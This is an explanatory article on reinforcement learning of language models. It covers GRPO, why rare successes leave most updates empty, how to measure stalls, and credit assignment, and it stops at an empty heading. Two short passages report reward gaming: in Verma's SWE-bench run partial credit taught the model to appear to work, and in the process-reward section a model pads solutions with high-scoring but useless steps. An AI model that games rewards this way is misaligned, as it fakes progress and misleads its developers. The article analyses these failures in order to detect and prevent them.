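# Rare Successes in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models, and Replaying Them from a Buffer

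## How a language model is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Language models first go through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on some worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. The method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than supplying a good one to copy, such as mathematics and programming.

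A model might solve a particular hard maths problem once in every 1,000 attempts. That rare correct solution should be very useful for training, because it shows that the model can already solve the problem and only needs to do so more often. The standard procedure makes poor use of it. When the problem comes up, the model typically makes a dozen or so attempts, which all fail and provide no training signal. If a correct solution does appear, it contributes to one small change in the weights, and then the training program discards it.

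### The training loop

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about running this kind of training on one or a few GPUs, breaks a step into roughly these stages:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. For each prompt the model generates a group of G complete outputs, called rollouts. It samples its tokens at random, so the rollouts differ. If the model acts in an environment, by calling tools for instance, a rollout includes all the turns. The program also records the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
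3. A verifier, which is a program or another model, decides whether each rollout succeeded and so sets its reward. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The program compares each reward with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage: how much better it did than the group average.
5. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely.
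6. The program discards the rollouts, copies the new weights to the software that generates text, and starts again with new prompts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The verifier checked the final answers to maths questions, which the model had to write in a fixed format, and ran test cases on code. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

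The loop works well, but the 10,400 updates made only 1.6 passes through the question set, so each question came up once or twice and got 16 or 32 rollouts in the entire run. The success rate, p, is the probability that one rollout of the current model succeeds. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of yielding even one success in 32 rollouts.

More rollouts would help, but Verma notes that generating them is by far the slowest stage of the loop, because it is the only stage that has to run token by token. Reducing the arithmetic of the update by half therefore saves almost no time, while halving generation time makes the whole run nearly twice as fast.

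### From a reward to a change in the weights

To write the update down it helps to treat the model as a probability distribution over outputs, which reinforcement learning calls a policy and writes as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The basic update, the policy gradient, is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

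Here $N$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, $q$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything the model wrote before that token. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\dots)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely, and $A_i$ is the advantage of the rollout. For every token the model wrote, the update moves the weights in this direction by an amount proportional to how well the whole rollout did, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

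Everything now depends on the advantage, and so on what counts as "average". An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which takes the group itself as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

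where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, the brilliant step and the filler alike.

Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If the hard maths problem produces its one success in a group of 16, the mean is 1/16, the success gets an advantage of about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. The formula gives this rare success nearly four times the weight of a success in the evenly split group. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

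Many current recipes leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model from the software company JetBrains, describes one such recipe and calls its changes to GRPO standard among recent open systems. Leaving out the division matters more when successes are rare. With subtraction alone, the lone success in 16 gets +0.94 and a success in the evenly split group gets +0.5, so the rare success has less than twice the weight of the common one, rather than the nearly four times it has with the division.

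### On-policy data, the importance ratio and clipping

The policy gradient is correct only for rollouts that the current policy generated. Training on such rollouts is on-policy, while training on rollouts from an older version of the model, or from a different model, is off-policy. A batch starts to go off-policy after the first update made with it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warned in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced PPO, that taking several plain policy-gradient steps on the same data is "not well-justified" and often leads to destructively large updates.

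Their remedy starts from the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

If a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.12 now, its ratio is 1.2. The loop records probabilities at generation time so that it can compute this ratio later. Multiplying by the ratio lets old data stand in for new data by giving more weight to outputs the current model would write more often than before and less weight to those it would write less often.

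The exact ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, which can quickly become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole output has become about 21,000 times more likely, and that one rollout would dominate the batch. The exact ratio therefore has high variance, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify as the method's main drawback in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The usual form of GRPO avoids this by giving each token only its own ratio. This is stable but only partly corrects the mismatch, because it ignores how likely the current model is to reach that point in the text. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, attribute some training collapses to this omission.

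The other half of the PPO remedy is clipping, which ignores any further gain once the ratio leaves a fixed interval around 1. Putting the pieces together gives each token a score $L_{i,t}$:

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

GRPO maximises the average of these scores, less a penalty for moving too far from a reference model:

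$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{L_{i,t}}{G\,T_i}\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the groups of rollouts that the old policy generated for them.
- $G$ is the group size, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $A_i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ are the advantage and the importance ratio from above. Dividing by $G\,T_i$ gives every rollout in the group the same total weight, whatever its length.
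- $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)$ replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which makes the interval 0.8 to 1.2.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Many recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero.

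If the token with probability 0.10 belongs to a successful rollout, the update raises its probability until it reaches 0.12, after which raising it further does not increase the objective for this batch. If the token belongs to a failed rollout, the update lowers its probability until it reaches 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided. If a token from a failed rollout has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.3 for example, the clip does not apply and the update still lowers its probability.

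Clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but not the ratio itself, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, so it doesn't put a hard limit on how far the model can move. All tokens share the same weights, so an update from one token can move another token's ratio past its boundary.

Clipping is used because it worked well in experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty, the average was −0.39, which is worse than a random policy.

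Those were small networks controlling simulated robots, though, and the right interval for language models is much less settled. *Mellum2 Technical Report* uses 0.2 on the lower side and 0.28 on the upper, so that the probabilities of good tokens can rise further. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of the main R1 model, which puts the lower end of the interval below zero, where no ratio can reach it. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low value cuts off the learning signal from a significant number of tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

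How far off-policy ordinary training goes depends on how many updates the program makes per batch of rollouts. The original *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. R1-Zero's trainer generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, one per update, so the last portion came from a model 15 updates old. Tian and colleagues put the typical figure at four updates per batch and conclude that GRPO is almost never strictly on-policy. Yang and colleagues still class it as on-policy because the ratio only has to correct the small drift within one batch. They disagree mostly about what "on-policy" means, and a success stored hundreds of updates ago is off-policy under either definition.

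### Why most training discards its rollouts

In most of these systems, the program uses a rollout for one update, or a few, and then deletes it. The main reason is that the policy gradient assumes rollouts come from the current model. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, argue that language models change quickly with each update, so stored rollouts soon go stale and can destabilise training. There is also less pressure to save data than in robotics, where every attempt ties up a machine. A language model can attempt the same prompt any number of times, and for that reason Yang and colleagues say fresh sampling takes relatively few resources, although generation still takes up much of a training run.

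Habit may also be part of why researchers neglected data reuse. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* attributes this neglect to a widespread belief that good results require fresh data, and argues that using only fresh data is the wrong choice when generating it takes a lot of compute.

The alternative is a replay buffer, which stores past rollouts with their rewards and the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens when it wrote them. At each step, the training program draws some of these rollouts, usually alongside fresh ones, so a single success can contribute to many updates.

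### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements come up constantly in judging whether such training is healthy. Entropy describes how spread out the policy's choices are. At a single token it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $a$ and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability of that token given the text so far. The entropy of the policy is the average of $H$ over the tokens it writes. A model split evenly between two next tokens has an entropy of 0.69 there (with natural logarithms); at 99% to 1% the figure is 0.06. When entropy is low everywhere, the model writes nearly the same thing each time, and 16 rollouts explore little more than one would.

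The other measurement, pass@k, is the fraction of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single problem, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%.

In practice nobody knows p, and plugging an estimate of it into that formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard method is to draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

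$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The subtracted fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. The gap between the two methods is large when successes are rare. For example, with one correct sample out of 200, this formula gives a pass@100 of 50%, while the naive one gives 39%.

Pass@1 and pass@k for large k can change independently. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model on two maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts rose but pass@k did not. The paper interprets this to mean that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but did not add to its underlying ability.

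## Why rare successes leave most updates empty

If the model solves one problem only once in 1,000 attempts, only the rollouts for that problem are wasted. When most of the training set is this hard, each step uses as much compute as ever but teaches the model almost nothing.

### Equal rewards give zero advantage

The proof is short. Suppose all G rollouts in a group get the same reward $c$. Their mean is also $c$, so $r_i - \mathrm{mean} = 0$ for every rollout. The standard deviation is zero too, which would make the GRPO formula divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator and the result is zero. The group's whole contribution to the policy gradient is then

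$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} 0\cdot\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t}) = 0$$

whatever the rollouts contain. A near miss and a page of gibberish count the same if both get a reward of 0. The value of $c$ doesn't matter either, so a group of successes is just as empty as a group of failures. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give this proof for all-fail groups and draw the awkward conclusion that the problems at the edge of a model's ability are the least able to teach it anything.

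The true gradient on such a problem is not zero, but a small group in which every attempt fails gives an estimate of zero. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this stall a "finite-sample pathology". Without the division by the standard deviation, the on-policy estimate is correct on average, up to a factor of $(G-1)/G$, but nearly all of the information comes from the rare groups that contain a success.

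An all-fail group still affects the update in runs that keep the penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this case. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a checker can decide.) It used 190 maths problems on which a small model had either always succeeded or always failed in 512 rollouts. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update.

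The zero update also depends on subtracting the group average. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each failure a reward of −1 and kept that signal in all-fail groups, so training on those groups made the sampled failures less likely. When they restricted training to problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. So failures carry some information, which GRPO's baseline removes when every rollout in a group fails.

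### How often a group is mixed

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, all G fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all G succeed with probability $p^G$. Everything else is a mixed group:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For small $p$ the last term is negligible, and $(1-p)^G = 1 - Gp + \tfrac{G(G-1)}{2}p^2 - \dots$, so the probability is about $Gp$. Liao and colleagues derive the same result and show that the probability peaks at $p = 1/2$. Their rule of thumb is that training stalls when $Gp$ is far below 1 on most prompts.

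Take a step with 128 prompts and groups of 8, which makes 1,024 rollouts:

| Success rate p | Chance that a group is mixed | Mixed groups per step | Estimate from Gp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 127 | does not apply |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 73 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a success rate of 1%, about 10 groups are informative and the other 118, containing about 945 rollouts, have no effect. At 0.1%, there is an average of about one informative group per step, and 36% of steps contain no successes. Doubling G roughly doubles the number of informative groups at these success rates, but it also doubles the amount of text to generate.

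Problems in real training sets vary widely in difficulty, so the average reward is a poor guide to how many groups are mixed. Imagine two sets with an average reward of 0.1. In one, the model solves each problem 10% of the time, and 73 of the 128 groups are mixed. In the other, the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so no group is mixed. Liao and colleagues prove that the mixed-group curve is concave, so spreading the same average unevenly across problems can only reduce the number of mixed groups.

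### One success against seven failures

When successes are rare, a mixed group nearly always contains exactly one. At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, this holds for 97% of mixed groups. The update then reinforces one rollout and penalizes seven.

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, work out how lopsided the signs are. A rollout has a positive advantage if it succeeds and at least one of the others fails, and a negative advantage if it fails and at least one of the others succeeds:

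$$P(A>0)=p\,(1-p^{G-1}),\qquad P(A<0)=(1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big)$$

With groups of 8 and a success rate $p$ of 1%, 1.0% of all rollouts get a positive advantage and 6.7% get a negative one. As $p$ falls, the ratio of negative to positive advantages rises towards a limit of $G-1$, here 7. Sana and colleagues also measured more negative terms than positive ones early in training.

It's tempting to conclude that the failures outvote the success, but the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Without the division by the standard deviation, the lone success gets +0.875 and each of the seven failures gets −0.125. The two sides have equal total weight, at least in recipes that weight every rollout equally. (In recipes that weight every token equally, longer failures tip the balance.)

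The claim that the imbalance does harm therefore rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Sana and colleagues reason that abundant failures can suppress reasoning that was partly useful. A further argument is that making seven wrong answers less likely shifts probability to everything else the model might write, most of which is also wrong on a hard problem. Only the single positive term directly raises the probability of an answer known to be right. The experimental support is indirect. Sana and colleagues got higher rewards on several tasks by giving negative terms less weight.

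### The long wait between successes

A mixed group produces one update, and then the problem goes back into the dataset. How long does it take the model to solve the same problem again?

Suppose a training set has 10,000 problems, all with a success rate of 1%. At 128 prompts a step, each problem comes up every 78 steps, and about one time in 13 it gives a mixed group. So roughly 1,000 steps pass between useful updates on a given problem, while the model trains on about 10,000 mixed groups from other problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, the gap between useful updates is about 9,800 steps, nearly as long as R1-Zero's entire training run.

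The pessimistic argument is that those other updates can wipe out the small gain from one success on the problem before the next arrives. If they had no effect on the problem, its gains would slowly add up. That loss between successes is inferred, because the nearest experiments measure how training on some problems affects others but don't follow a single problem from one rare success to the next.

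The cleanest of them comes from *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on one hard problem, with and without an easy one. With the hard problem alone, reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, after which the model learned the problem quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one substantially, while adding a closely related one sped it up slightly. In a larger test, a model trained on 256 easy and 256 hard problems levelled off at a lower pass@32 on the hard ones than a model trained on the hard ones alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of on-policy training to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of problems where it earns none.

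*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a more severe case of undoing in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one problem at a time. Retraining on an earlier problem raised the model's successes on it from 11 of 16 rollouts to 16 of 16, but lowered its successes on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. This schedule is harsh because nothing in the batch helps preserve the model's other skills, so the result shows that large losses are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary mixed batches.

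Models also seem to lose correct solutions during ordinary training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that as training went on, the model became less likely to reproduce correct solutions that the base model had written, even as average accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues tracked which problems a model could solve over 20 passes through a maths dataset. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@256 on two benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%.

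*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a bigger gap, which should be interpreted more cautiously. In one reinforcement-learning run, the model solved 76.7% of AIME problems at some saved checkpoint but only 30% at the end. Forgetting may explain some of the gap, but chance can produce the same pattern. With a single attempt per checkpoint, a problem whose success rate stays at 30% has a 76% chance of being solved at at least one of four checkpoints.

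However, training on one problem often helps with others. R1-Zero saw each question only once or twice and still improved enormously, so what it learned from some questions must have carried over to others. Scattered successes should therefore slow learning the most when a hard problem needs something that the rest of the training set doesn't exercise. This is consistent with *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model trained on easy and hard problems together improved mainly on the easy ones and only marginally on the hard ones.

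Rare successes can still produce some learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined hard prompts that earlier researchers had labelled unlearnable because training barely improved performance on them despite occasional successes. Average reward on these prompts rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, about a third of the 0.112 for hard prompts labelled learnable. Easy prompts gained 0.380. But the experiment used only 1,023 prompts, so each came up far more often than it would in a set of 10,000 with the same batch size. The safest conclusion is that scattering successes across updates slows learning, but it remains unproven whether it can stop learning altogether.

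### A stable run that learned nothing

Verma describes a stall in a much more realistic setting, SWE-bench, which is a benchmark of real bugs from software projects on GitHub. The model issues commands to explore and edit the code, and the project's own tests are used to check whether the bug is gone. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 of these bugs, in six successive versions of the run.

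The first version used a plain pass-or-fail reward and collapsed within about 30 steps. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens. The later versions changed the recipe in stages, and the sixth was stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. By then the model clearly wasn't getting better at fixing bugs. Average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, which is a lower bar than fixing the bug, and the highest rewards still came from the same bugs as before.

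Checking for groups with equal rewards would have missed this stall, because from the fourth version on, Verma's reward included partial credit for actions such as running commands and producing a code change. This credit removed the all-zero groups and gave the model a gradient to follow, but the gradient pushed it towards appearing to work rather than solving the task. Detecting a stall in such a run requires counting successes from the tests and ignoring the total reward.

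The 5% figure isn't extreme compared with those in the table above, either. If every bug had a 5% success rate, about a third of all groups of eight would contain a success. Since the top rewards kept coming from the same bugs, the successes were probably concentrated there, leaving most of the others with none. Verma also blames the size of the model, the small number of bugs, and giving only one final reward for about ten turns of work. The run shows what a stall looks like, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure came from rare success alone.

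### Measuring the stall

Three measurements, all based on the verifier's pass-or-fail verdict, reveal most stalls:

- the share of groups in each step that are all-fail, logged separately from the share that are all-success;
- the number of prompts that the model has never solved during the run, along with how many rollouts each has had;
- the number of successes on each prompt at each visit, so that a prompt going from 0 to 1 to 3 out of 8 looks different from one going from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

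The split in the first measurement matters because many training programs log only the combined share of groups with equal rewards. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a run on a maths dataset with groups of 8 and found such groups in 59% of its 16,882 steps, rising from 54% early on to 62% late. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained an agent on simulated household tasks, the share averaged 42% and drifted down. A rising share can mean that the model is failing more problems on every attempt or solving more of them on every attempt, so neither trend alone shows whether training is going well. Verma advises reading the two shares separately, because many all-fail groups mean that the task is too hard and many all-success groups mean that it is too easy.

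A run with a high all-fail share may still be learning. Verma nearly stopped a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths because 70% of its steps had zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the rest. In another of Verma's runs, the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps, so the model had nothing to learn from. A learning run differs from a stalled one in that some mixed groups appear and the all-fail share then starts to fall.

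*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. The share is therefore a useful indicator of performance, but the correlation is little evidence that a lower share causes better performance, since a better model will fail completely on fewer problems whatever made it better.

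The pool of never-solved prompts can be large. Qu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used maths training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Training on such a pool can lower accuracy as well as waste compute. Liao and colleagues took 4,500 prompts with no correct rollout in an earlier run and trained on them with 32 rollouts per prompt. Average accuracy on six benchmarks declined during training, and they attributed the decline to the model overfitting to the few prompts it could solve.

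A prompt that the model has failed in a few attempts may still be solvable. After eight failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 31%, and it takes 128 failures to lower that limit to 2.3%. Chakma and colleagues retested 218 prompts that they had excluded because at least one training run never earned a reward on them. With 128 fresh attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. They also found that selecting hard prompts using 8 to 16 rollouts each gave a noticeably different set when they repeated the measurement. Judging a prompt hopeless therefore requires counting successes over many visits.

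Training sometimes stalls for reasons other than the task's difficulty. In Verma's first attempt at a simple arithmetic puzzle, every rollout hit a limit of 256 tokens before finishing, so all of them failed. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the truncated share to about 3%, and the model then nearly solved the task. A verifier that can't find the answer in the output has the same effect. Reading a few dozen failed rollouts will usually reveal either problem, and is worth doing before changing the training algorithm.

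## Which part of a successful output earns the credit

Suppose a model finally solves the hard maths problem with a 200-token solution. The verifier checks only the final answer, so its verdict doesn't show which tokens made the solution work. This is called the credit assignment problem. It matters for replay because the model trains on the whole stored solution, including incidental wording as well as the idea that solved the problem.

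GRPO makes no attempt to solve it, since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows from having a single reward at the end, and draw out a consequence: the advantage factors out of the sum over tokens. A rollout's contribution to the update is therefore

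$$A_i\,\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Each rollout contributes to the update one number times the direction that makes its whole text more likely, so the update can favour one rollout over another but not one part of a rollout over the rest.

### One success against many

In a toy example, three of an output's 200 tokens decide whether the answer is right, and the model picks the right token 10% of the time at each of them. Its success rate is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. At each of the other 197 tokens, the model is equally likely to pick either of two equally good words, such as "so" and "thus".

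Suppose also that each choice has its own parameter, which sets the odds between its two options. If the model picks an option that had probability $\pi$, the gradient pushes the parameter towards that option by $1-\pi$. The advantage multiplies every push equally, so we can leave it out. A success therefore pushes the parameter for each decisive token by 0.9. It also pushes the parameter for each incidental token by 0.5, towards whichever word happened to appear.

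Now take $k$ different successes. They all contain the three right tokens, so the push on each of those grows to $0.9k$. But about half of them contain "so" and half "thus", and those pushes mostly cancel. This doesn't depend on even odds, because the average push at any choice that has no effect on success is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

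If the model wrote "so" 90% of the time and "thus" otherwise, nine pushes of 0.1 towards "so" would balance one push of 0.9 towards "thus". Over $k$ different successes, this leaves only random drift, which typically grows as the square root of $k$. Replaying a single success $k$ times involves no cancellation, so the push towards its incidental wording and the push towards what made it succeed both grow as $k$.

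| What the model trains on | Push on a decisive token | Typical push on an incidental token |
|---|---|---|
| One success, once | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The same success 25 times | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Five different successes, 5 times each | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| 25 different successes | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The incidental tokens also outnumber the decisive ones. In a single success, the 197 incidental pushes together are about 4.5 times as large as the three decisive ones, when combined as perpendicular directions. It takes about 20 different successes for the two totals to become equal. Replaying one success leaves the ratio at 4.5, however many times it is repeated.

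Replaying a success repeats its accidental parts along with the parts that caused it to succeed, so only distinct successes can separate the two. A buffer with five different solutions to a problem is more useful than a buffer with one, even if the model trains on each buffer equally often. A low-entropy model that writes nearly the same solution every time provides few distinct successes, however often it succeeds.

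The failures in the same group barely offset the credit that a success gives to incidental tokens. In a group of 16 with one success, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the success pushes an incidental token by 0.47. The 15 failures push it in random directions that typically add up to only 0.12.

Real models are more complicated than this. Because tokens share weights, the pushes on "so" and "thus" can also cancel across different problems. Two correct solutions may rest on different ideas, in which case their decisive tokens differ. The push on a token also shrinks as the token becomes more likely.

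### How few tokens decide

Experiments have found proportions similar to three tokens in 200. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. The predictions for the next token had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other.

The team then had the original model write the answers, but took the next token from a trained version wherever the two clearly disagreed. On the 2025 AIME, changing an average of 13 tokens per answer, or 1.5% of the text, raised accuracy from about 5% to over 14%. That matched the gain from the milder of the two training recipes. Matching the stronger recipe's 33% accuracy took 230 changed tokens per answer, or 6.5% of the text. Putting a similar number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased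 the gains.

Most of the swapped-in tokens from the original model looked reasonable to a human reader, so people can't reliably find a success's decisive tokens by reading it. An alternative that takes little compute is to look for tokens where the model was uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) restricted the update to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and attributed nearly all of the performance gain to them.

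But a token can be uncertain without affecting whether the output succeeds. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy also flags choices between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's", and *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the same objection about stylistic tokens. In the toy case, the choice between "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 0.69 and each decisive choice only 0.33, so an entropy filter would keep the incidental choice and drop the ones that led to success.

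### Estimating value along the way

A more direct approach is to measure how the chance of success changes as the output unfolds. The value $V(s_t)$ of a partial output $s_t$ is the probability that the current model will succeed if it continues from there. Each token then earns the change in value that it brings about:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

After the last token, the value equals the reward. In the toy success, the value starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 at the three decisive tokens. These tokens get credit equal to the increases, which are 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, and the other tokens get none.

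Value-based credit gives the first decisive token only 0.009, but it does so in every rollout that gets the token right, which is one in ten, including those that fail later. Uniform credit rewards the token only in the one rollout in 1,000 that succeeds. On average the two methods reinforce the token equally, but the value-based one does so with far less noise.

The values are hard to know, so PPO trains its second network to predict them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such a network on a 7-billion-parameter maths model by having it choose the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Instead of using a network, VinePPO has the current model write nine new continuations from each reasoning step and takes the fraction that succeed as the estimate. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO on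 the 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long on a smaller one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time on the larger model and one-third on the smaller.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found a much less favourable result when they compared the method with GRPO and counted every generated token. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, sampling four continuations from each of five points in every solution. Those continuations made up 91% of the generated text. After the same number of updates, the method led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. After the same number of tokens, it had made only 50 updates, compared with GRPO's 584, and was 14.3 points behind. After the same training time, it was 7.8 points behind.

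Variants that needed less compute trailed GRPO by less. One modelled on VinePPO was 1.1 points behind at equal training time in a separate test with longer solutions, and a small learned predictor that needs no continuations roughly tied with GRPO at equal tokens. This comparison is more relevant for anyone deciding whether to add value estimates to GRPO, but it is weak evidence about rare successes, because even the model that did worst at equal tokens solved 26% of the test problems. When nearly every group fails, GRPO learns much less per token, so value estimates might compare more favorably.

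Rare success also makes the estimates worse. If the true value at some point is 0.01, there is a 91% chance that all nine continuations from that point fail, giving an estimate of zero. In the toy success, most of the credit would then go to the last one or two decisive tokens, and the first decisive token would usually get none.

### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step of a solution. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) argues that this scoring is itself credit assignment. Training the model requires labels for the steps. One well-known dataset, PRM800K, consists of human judgements of individual steps. Math-Shepherd instead samples continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. This moves the computation for continuations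 to before the run, but Yang and colleagues report that labels made this way are often worse than human ones.

Step scores also create a new way to cheat. If training maximises their sum, the model can gain by adding safe steps that score well and contribute nothing. Zhang describes a remedy called PURE, which values a partial solution by the worst step still to come:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}\big]$$

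where $r_{t'}$ is the score of step $t'$. Padding can't raise a minimum, so it no longer pays.

### Hindsight credit for agents

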